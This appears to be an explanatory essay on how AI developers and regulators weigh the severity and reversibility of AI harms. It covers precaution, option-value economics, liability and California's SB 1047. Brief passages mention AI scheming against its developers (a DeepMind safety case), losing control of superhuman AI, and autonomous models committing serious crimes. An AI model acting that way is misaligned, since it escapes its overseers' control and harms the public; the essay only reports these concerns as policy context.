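# Why AI developers and regulators disagree about the severity and reversibility of AI harms

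## What severity and reversibility mean, and who takes which side

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that regulate it disagree about when to step in over its harms, with companies and officials on both sides. Some want binding rules before an AI system hurts anyone, because they expect some failures to be very large and impossible to undo. Others would wait for actual harm and respond with lawsuits, repairs and narrow laws. They think people can recover from most failures, and they worry that rules written too early will block useful products and miss the real dangers.

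Elon Musk, the owner of Tesla and SpaceX, expressed the first view in September 2023 after the AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of technology executives at the US Senate. He told reporters that government has "to be proactive rather than reactive" because a failure of AI could do grave damage (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Musk thought the chance that AI would kill everyone was low but above zero, so his argument depends on the possible harm being very large but does not require it to be likely.

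David Sacks was President Donald Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026 and still chairs his council of science advisers. In a September 2026 interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of such warnings, "I think this is becoming a panic." Sacks acknowledges some dangers. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he describes Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, as "at the level of a cyber weapon". But he wants evidence of a problem before the government acts, and he objects to acting in a "knee-jerk way".

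### Two measures of harm

Severity is how large a harm is, measured in deaths, money or lasting damage to institutions. Reversibility is how much of the harm people can undo afterwards, and how much time and money that takes. A harm can score high on one and low on the other. If a city's software issues a wrong parking fine, the harm is small and a refund undoes it. If a chatbot gives one patient's diagnosis to an employer, the harm is small on a national scale, but nobody can make the employer forget it. If trading programs crash a stock market for an hour, investors may lose billions, but the exchange can cancel the trades and restore most of the money. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be both severe and irreversible, and much of the argument for acting early is about such harms.

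Some definitions of severity include reversibility, and others do not. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a method for ranking AI risks, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of the damage. Under the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, a human rights impact can be severe because of how grave it is, how many people it affects, or how hard it is to restore them to their earlier position. Any one of these is enough, so the leaked diagnosis could count as severe just because it is permanent. EU law also partly links the two. Article 7(2)(i) of the AI Act makes reversibility one of the criteria for adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, but says that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. A discriminatory refusal of a loan therefore does not count as easily reversible, even if the bank corrects it within a week.

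There is also no agreed point at which harm becomes severe. The AI developer Google DeepMind excludes any harm that happens regularly, includes anything that permanently destroys humanity, and leaves the cases in between for society to decide. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined the company's argument that a model is unable to work covertly against its developers, and criticised this gap. They noted that a comparable argument in medicine would name specific outcomes for patients, and one in the car industry would use a scale of injuries. People who agree that severe harms need rules in advance can therefore still disagree about nearly every model.

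Reversibility matters to the choice of rules because most legal remedies work by repairing harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) gives irreversible harm more weight because it removes the possibility of repair or compensation. A court can still order a payment to a bereaved family, but the payment does not bring back the person who died.

### Irreversible for whom

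A death is final for the person who dies, but it often leads a society to correct the cause: investigators find the fault, the maker changes the product, and the next buyer is safer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded dangers like that of asbestos because they lacked proof, in this case of a link to lung disease, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Many governments still banned asbestos, though this could not undo the harm to its victims.

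A system such as a power grid or a financial market is harder to classify. Operators can usually restart a grid within hours or days, but if an attack destroys large transformers, replacing them may take a year or more. After a market failure, some savers who have lost trust will stay away even once engineers have fixed the software. Irreversibility at this level depends mostly on how much time and money recovery takes, and also on how far a failure spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points to feedback loops and cascades between connected systems, and argues that where the connections are close, even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour caution.

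*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the point into a formula for AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf:

EH = PHA × SGH × BR

In this model, expected harm is the probability that the agent takes a harmful action, times the severity of the harm, times its "blast radius", or how widely people feel it. The model splits harm into a reversible and an irreversible part. Its central result is that reviewing the agent's actions or undoing their effects cannot substitute for preventing irreversible harm by removing the agent's ability to cause it. This is partly true by definition, since irreversible harm cannot be undone. The practical difficulty is estimating beforehand how much of a possible loss would be irreversible.

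Harm to humanity as a whole may be impossible to correct later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to what intelligent life could become. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article on whether states have a duty to regulate AI, contrasts climate change, which is slow enough to allow some trial and error, with losing control of an AI more intelligent than people, where "we might only have one opportunity to get this right". The article also concedes that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses such a threat.

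Someone who thinks mainly about individual victims has good reason to trust lawsuits and recalls, which have made many products safer. These remedies are useless against extinction, but the case for early rules does not depend on that risk. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares today's most capable models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people if they are poorly designed. He therefore calls for testing before release. He reserves the comparison with nuclear materials, and the harsher rules that might go with it, for later systems that threaten humanity.

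### Acting before harm and reacting to it

Lawyers call rules that apply before anyone is hurt "ex ante" and remedies that follow harm "ex post". The mildest ex ante measure is disclosure, under which developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Stricter measures require developers to test their models, secure them against theft and report dangerous incidents. The strictest is an approval regime, which bars developers from releasing a product until a public body, or a tester it authorises, has cleared it. Amodei's proposal comes close to an approval regime. An outside body would test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

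*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that legal scholars favor setting rules in advance because such rules shape a system's design for everyone, while a lawsuit compensates only the people who sue. One of those scholars, Matthew Scherer, adds that AI development does not become harder to regulate because the finished system is hard to control.

The tools for reacting to harm are older, and most of them already apply to AI. *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, lists consumer protection law, product recalls, and liability for negligence and defective design. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation, doubts that legislators can write good rules for harms they have not yet seen. She gives the example of early rules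 that required a man with a flag in front of every car. Legislators were thinking of runaway horses, but a car was easier to control than a horse, and pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car.

Howell also cites a count of 123 incidents in which AI caused harm in 2023, a tiny share of that year's uses of AI. The count is fair evidence about everyday harm but weak evidence about the danger Musk described, because we can't infer much about rare, very large events from a count of frequent ones, and the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

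The two approaches overlap in practice, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would, for that reason, rely on product liability and market pressure instead of an approval regime. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person will have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

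### The precautionary principle

People who want early rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and has weak and strong forms. The standard weak form is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It covers any threat to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio form allows a legislature to regulate AI on incomplete evidence if the measure is cost-effective, while the Wingspread form would require a developer to show that a model is safe.

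The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle as a truism and rejects the strong form as "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. This argument has some force for AI, since a model that a regulator holds back might have found a drug, or found a flaw in hospital software before an attacker did. Sunstein still thinks that even a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and a good deal of money.

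He also notes that each regulatory tool has its own version of the precautionary principle, from a duty to disclose up to a ban that lasts until the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk. This range clarifies part of the AI dispute. Howell describes the principle as allowing an activity only if it is guaranteed to cause no harm, or harm below a set level, which is close to the strong form. A disclosure law is much closer to the weak form, so her objections apply less to it.

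Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, has tried to say when strong precaution is reasonable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, one should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the safe minimum.
3. The other options could end in unacceptable outcomes.
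4. Those outcomes are realistic.

For AI, the second and fourth conditions seem the most contested. Sacks told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe, which amounts to denying the fourth. Howell stresses how much society stands to gain, so she would presumably deny the second. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues, by contrast, that AI's benefits do not justify delaying regulation when the possible loss is catastrophic.

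### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980 a problem that both sides face. Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once the damage was obvious, change was hard. Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

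Collingridge's remedy was to prefer correctable decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse cheaply. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, for instance, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held to be impossible. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, and that some of the options under development should always be correctable.

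Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. It asked for disclosure first, to collect evidence for better laws. He now considers the risks clear enough to justify binding laws. Sacks, looking at the same models, thinks the evidence to justify them is still missing.

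### Who has held which position

Musk says in Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* that almost everyone at the 2023 Senate forum raised a hand in support of regulation. But Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that the executives endorsed the idea only loosely and that there was little consensus on what regulation would look like. Positions have since become more definite, and several have changed.

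| Who | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: supports disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 | 2026: asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases |
| OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT | September 2023: its chief executive, Sam Altman, attends the Senate forum | July 2026: Altman supports pacing the advance of AI |
| Meta, which owns Facebook | September 2023: its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attends the same forum | July 2025: declines to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI |
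| White House | October 2023, under Joe Biden: an executive order on AI safety standards and testing | January 2026, under Trump: a deregulatory approach; June 2026: an executive order with a somewhat larger role for government |
| California's legislature | August 2024: passes SB 1047, a bill with safety duties before any harm | September 2025: passes SB 53, a disclosure law |
| California's governor, Gavin Newsom | September 2024: vetoes SB 1047 | September 2025: signs SB 53 |
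| European Commission | April 2021: proposes the AI Act | November 2025: proposes changes that ease compliance with it |

Altman's statement comes from CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, and the description of Trump's approach comes from Bove (2026), *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Policymakers can change position without changing their view of the danger. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed a lighter one a year later, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, says the changes to the AI Act help with compliance without altering the level of protection.

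Officials also do not always want more caution than the companies. In October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). A month earlier, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own, without an approval regime or an exemption from antitrust law.

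## When waiting for harm is the better choice, and when it is not

Sacks wants more evidence before the government acts, and Amodei thinks it already has enough. Economists have studied the general problem behind this disagreement for fifty years, which is whether people who expect to know more later should act now or wait. The answer depends on whether they can undo a mistake and where the new knowledge comes from.

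### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner could develop now or later, when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it as wilderness. An owner who waits can still build if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but once the land is developed, nobody can restore it, even if the wilderness turns out to be precious. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk, because it keeps both choices open until better information arrives. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

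Economists call this extra value "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together. Waiting has no quasi-option value if people can easily reverse a mistake or won't learn anything by waiting. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible. A fishing company can't use its boats for anything else, and a start-up that closes while waiting for a permit may never reopen.

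Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends a narrower one based on option value, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should spend money or take other precautions to preserve the option of preventing it later. For AI, a government could require every developer to keep the ability to withdraw a model. If the model proves safe, the developer has paid for an ability it never uses, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance. Sunstein adds a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case.

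He has reservations about his own principle, which he calls "admittedly vague". In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), he points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska means five years without that oil. Delay can therefore cause irreversible losses too, which must be compared with the losses it prevents.

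Sunstein also distinguishes option value from another meaning of "irreversible", the loss of something that nothing else can replace, such as a species. He thinks this second meaning can guide how people think about a loss but doesn't imply any particular policy. People who warn that AI could permanently damage democracy often mean this kind of loss, which the calculations below don't capture.

### A worked example

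Suppose a company has an AI system that would yield a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. (The unit could be a billion dollars.) There is a 5% chance that the system is harmful, in which case it does 300 of harm as soon as people use it. People can later undo a share *r* of that harm. If the harm appears in the first period, the company withdraws the system for the second. Releasing the system now is then worth:

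10 + 9.5 − 15(1 − *r*)

The 10 is the benefit in the first period. The 9.5 is the second period's benefit, also 10, times the 95% chance that the system is still in use. The last term is 5% of 300, reduced by the share of the harm that people can undo.

The company could instead hold the system back for one period while a laboratory runs a test that reveals the truth. It would lose the first period's benefit but avoid the harm altogether, so this choice is worth 9.5. Releasing now is better only if *r* exceeds one third.

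If no such test exists and only use can reveal the harm, a company that holds the system back gives up a benefit and then faces the same risk one period later. The table shows the value of each choice.

| Choice | Harm of 300, none undone | Harm of 300, half undone | Harm of 3,000, none undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4.5 | 12 | −130.5 |
| Hold back for a test, release if safe | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
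| Hold back without a test, then release | −5 | 2.5 | −140 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Severity, reversibility and the source of learning can each alone change the company's best choice. If the harm is 300 and nobody can undo it, the company should wait for a test if there is one, and release now if there isn't. If people can undo half of the harm, the company should release now whether or not there is a test. If the harm is 3,000 and there is no test, the company should never release the system, even though the chance of harm is still 5%.

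Real tests miss some dangers. For the irreversible harm of 300, waiting for the test is better than releasing now only if the test catches at least about two thirds of harmful systems. For the harm of 3,000, it has to catch about 94%, or the company would do better never to release. A test that is accurate enough to be worth waiting for when the harm is moderate can therefore be too weak to help when the harm is extreme.

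A small trial is another way to learn. If the company gives the system to a tenth of its users, and the benefit and harm both shrink to a tenth, a trial that reveals the truth is worth 9, twice as much as a full release. But some harms do not shrink with the number of users. One person in a trial who learns to make a dangerous virus could cause the full harm of 300, and the trial would then be worth −4.5.

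### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Two formal models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite conclusions, largely because their assumptions about learning differ. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". The better the technology is by then, the greater the damage, and some sectors will be unable to switch back.

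In this model, society learns about the danger just by letting time pass. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and assume that, if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average. By their rule for updating beliefs, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once

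gain from switching now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

where the loss includes all future damage, discounted to the present. The best path starts slowly, with the least dangerous sectors, and speeds up later. In their numerical example, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

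A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it could do is large. One reason is that the possible damage grows along with the technology. The other is that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices few of them. If the possible damage is smaller than what the sector produces with the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt more of it.

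Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. If that is impractical, they suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies in less dangerous sectors adopt the technology when they choose but make those in the most dangerous sectors wait.

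The economist Joshua Gans questions the assumption that people learn just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms come to light through use. If half the economy adopts a harmful AI system in the first of two periods, there is a 50% chance of discovering the harm before the second. If everyone adopts it, discovery is certain. When people can also reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth:

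*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

Here *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage, *μ* is the chance that the system is harmful, and *δ* is the weight given to the second period. Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 50 and both periods count equally. Without any learning, a planner should refuse the system if the chance of harm is above 20%. Because use reveals the truth, the planner should now accept it up to a chance of one third. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in its general formula for this limit where his payoff implies a plus, so it gives a higher figure.)

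| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans |
|---|---|---|
| How people discover harm | By letting time pass, whatever the level of use | By using AI, and sooner if more people use it |
| Whether adopters can go back | Some sectors cannot | Either everyone can or nobody can |
| Best speed of adoption | Slow at first, then faster | Immediate if adoption is reversible, unless harm is too likely |
| If adoption is irreversible | Delay is worth more as damage grows | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may try some adoption to learn |

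When Gans assumes instead that researchers can find the harm in a laboratory and that adoption is irreversible, he also finds that a planner who is optimistic about AI should slow down. The older work on option value depends on the same assumption about learning. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land.

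Gans thinks testing before release works well for drugs, building codes and many physical products, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a test could find that a chatbot makes it harder to assess students but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A change to a social media algorithm can look harmless at first but affect how people behave once millions use it. Regulators may learn very little about such harms from a long delay before release.

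Gans's case for speed addresses job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he connected catastrophic harm mainly with future, more general AI. His argument is much weaker for a harm that people could not survive even once, since they could not use what they learned from it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so their 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. They also accept that early adoption might help people learn, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

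A commentary on the opinion website Project Syndicate recommends a middle course of running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and finding ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention trying the technology in a few sectors first.

### When lawsuits are enough

Even when releasing now is the right choice, someone has to give the company a reason to be careful. Sacks would leave much of this to product liability, which the European Union is also extending to software. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard conditions for choosing between liability and regulation in a paper that appeared in a law journal in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four:

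1. **Knowledge.** Liability works better if companies know more about the risk than regulators do, and regulation works better if regulators know more.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability is weaker if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
3. **Chance of a lawsuit.** Liability is weaker if victims cannot tell who harmed them, or if each lost too little to sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts are needed only after harm, while a regulator costs money even if nothing goes wrong.

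If a tree's owner cuts it down and it hits a neighbour's garage, all four conditions favour liability. The owner knows the tree better than any agency, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the owner can probably pay. For asbestos and nuclear accidents, the second and third conditions favour regulation, because the losses can be larger than a company's assets and, with asbestos, the illness may take decades to appear.

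Waiting for harm makes sense for some AI harms but not others. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can pay and the customer knows whom to sue, so liability works well. If a stranger commits fraud with a chatbot's help, the victim may never learn which model the stranger used. If someone starts a pandemic with AI's help, no developer could pay for the damage. Knowledge of the risks is also split between developers, who usually know their own models best, and governments, some of which know more about weapons.

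Shavell also shows why a country may want both liability and regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an example in which an accident costs anything from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on who causes it. The regulator can't tell people apart, so it has to set one standard for everyone, and the best standard requires spending $86.12 on care. If people have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than this standard. If people have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard works better.

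With the richer group, the best policy is to use both liability and the standard, and lower the standard to $70. Most people will spend more than that anyway because they fear a lawsuit, so the standard only has to constrain the rest. With the poorer group, liability is so weak that adding it to the standard makes no difference. A low standard combined with liability can therefore be better than either alone, provided companies have enough to lose.

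### When the harm is more than a company can pay

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000, so they have too little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof".

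The same arithmetic applies to a very large company if the possible harm is larger still. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million because it can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. The safeguard is worth buying for society because it would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm. But it would save the developer only $25 million a year, so a developer that considers only its own legal bills won't buy it. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the developer's saving would fall to $12.5 million.

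This is a problem only for very large harms. The same developer could pay for $1 billion of damage in full, and liability would then give it the right incentive as long as victims sued. Developers also have reasons to be careful besides lawsuits, since they want to keep their customers, and their staff do not want to die in a catastrophe. Even so, liability is weakest for the harms that most worry people who want early rules.

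One solution is to require developers to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, the person with $100,000 has to buy $500,000 of cover and pays a premium of $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point now saves that person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 without insurance. This works only if the insurer can see how careful each customer is. Otherwise it must charge careful and careless customers the same, and insurance can make people less careful. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement may then be better, though it excludes people with little money whose activity would be worth the risk.

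In the trillion-dollar example, the developer would need about $350 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself. An insurer offering that much would have to be able to pay it, and would have to inspect the developer's models and security before a release to judge how careful the developer is. Compulsory insurance therefore brings back much of what people who prefer liability hoped to avoid, because a developer can't operate until an outside inspector is satisfied. The main difference is that the inspector is a private company that loses money if it is wrong.

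Courts could also make developers pay extra, as punitive damages, for near misses, which are small accidents that might have been catastrophes. In the same example, even with liability, the developer ignores $950 million of expected harm a year. Suppose a small accident that shows the same fault has a 5% chance of happening each year. If a court awarded $19 billion for each such accident, the developer would expect to pay that $950 million a year, and it could afford each award.

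This would work only if near misses were much more common than disasters. If a near miss were as rare as the disaster, the award would have to be $950 billion, which the developer could not pay. Someone must also have suffered enough harm to sue, and the court must estimate how likely the catastrophe was. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also limited such awards, holding that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss cost its victims $10 million, the award would usually be no more than about $90 million, far less than the $19 billion needed.

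### Harms that nobody can list in advance

These weaknesses of liability do not prove that regulation would work better. In *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024), Howell argues that regulators can't manage a harm they can't describe. She says they must first define the harm, detect it, and design something that prevents or limits it. The remedy must then work, seldom raise false alarms or miss real harms, and cost less than the harm it prevents.

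Howell thinks this process fails at the first step for large language models, because nobody can list all their possible harms beforehand. People use the models for countless purposes, and even their developers don't know why they produce a particular answer. She argues that developers who follow the EU's AI Act or the US government's voluntary risk framework will, at best, manage harms that people already know or can anticipate. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she prefers rules for specific applications to general rules for all AI.

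Her argument is strong against long checklists, which can give false confidence, but weaker against rules that don't depend on a list. A government does not need to know which harm will occur to require developers to report accidents, release systems in stages and keep the ability to withdraw them. That ability is most valuable when people are unsure what will happen. Regulators can also already name some severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and test for them.

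A related objection is that governments should not act on risks that nobody can measure. The computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* hold that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities.

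Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction by breaking it into parts, such as whether AI will surpass people in general ability, whether it will pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and whether a less capable species survives a more capable one. Each part has some precedent, and multiplying their probabilities gives an overall estimate. The precedents are loose, though, and small errors in each part can produce a large error in the total.

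Tokson goes further and recommends "maximin", the worst-case rule that Gardiner would allow only under four conditions. This is harder to defend. In the worked example with an irreversible harm of 300 and no test, a company following maximin would never release the system, because the worst result of releasing it is a large loss. The company would make the same choice whether the chance of harm was one in 20 or one in a billion. Tokson's more modest claim, that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, does not depend on maximin. He also accepts that regulation could be a mistake if it would prevent benefits larger than the harms.

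Howell accepts something similar from the other side. She writes that if a real catastrophe is possible and nobody knows how likely it is, the time to block a release is when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. The worked example gives a rough threshold. With no test and an irreversible harm of 300, releasing the system is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 6.5%. With a harm of 3,000, the limit is about 0.7%. Officials need to judge only whether the chance is above or below the limit, so they don't need an exact probability.

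Even that can be hard to judge. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or something equally bad, at 10% or more. That is far above both limits, but it concerns AI in general, especially future systems, so a regulator can't use it to judge how dangerous the next model is.

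## California's vetoed safety bill and the disclosure laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on AI developers before any harm occurred and liability afterward. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure requirements and dropped most of the rest. The written objections of the companies SB 1047 would have regulated show which of them doubted the danger and which objected only to the bill's remedy.

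### What SB 1047 required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing to do so.

Under the bill, a developer had to protect a model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test it for danger, all before training. Before release, the developer had to run those tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have 72 hours to report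 a safety incident to the state.

The bill did not require an agency to approve models in advance. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, made that point with two colleagues in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

"Critical harm" covered four things:

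- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it counted only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information already make possible. The definition did not depend on whether the harm could be reversed, so a cyberattack that cost $500 million would have counted even if engineers had restored every system within a week.

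### When the state could have sued

California's Attorney General could sue over any breach, but could seek a fine only if the breach had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The limit was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first breach, and 30% for later ones. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

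An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, did not depend on harm. If a developer had skipped its tests, the state could have asked a court to stop the release.

The fines look small compared with a $500 million disaster, so most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages. The bill required courts to disregard any corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid paying. That would have stopped a rich company from using a poor subsidiary to avoid damages, but the company still could not have paid in full for harm that exceeded its total assets.

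Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* corrects critics' common claim that the bill would have required developers to prove that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Even the earlier drafts required only "reasonable assurance", and the final text required "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Compliance would have depended partly on how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers.

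### What the developers wanted instead

On 23 July 2024, before the last round of amendments, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It thought models would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. But it objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits over the quality of a company's precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody knew which precautions worked, so the state might well enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

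Anthropic proposed replacing most of this enforcement with liability for catastrophes that actually occurred. Each company would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state could sue before a catastrophe if a company published nothing, failed to follow its own protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if a criminal had used the model to cause it. Anthropic argued in the letter that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

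This proposal has the usual weakness of liability. It would give a large company good reason to prevent a $500 million cyberattack, but less reason to prevent a pandemic, because it could never pay for the damage. Anthropic also thought the plan would appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", although most of the harm would fall on other people.

Legislators accepted many of the changes, including dropping a planned Frontier Model Division and narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about injunctions before harm occurred and the state's power to set binding rules for auditors.

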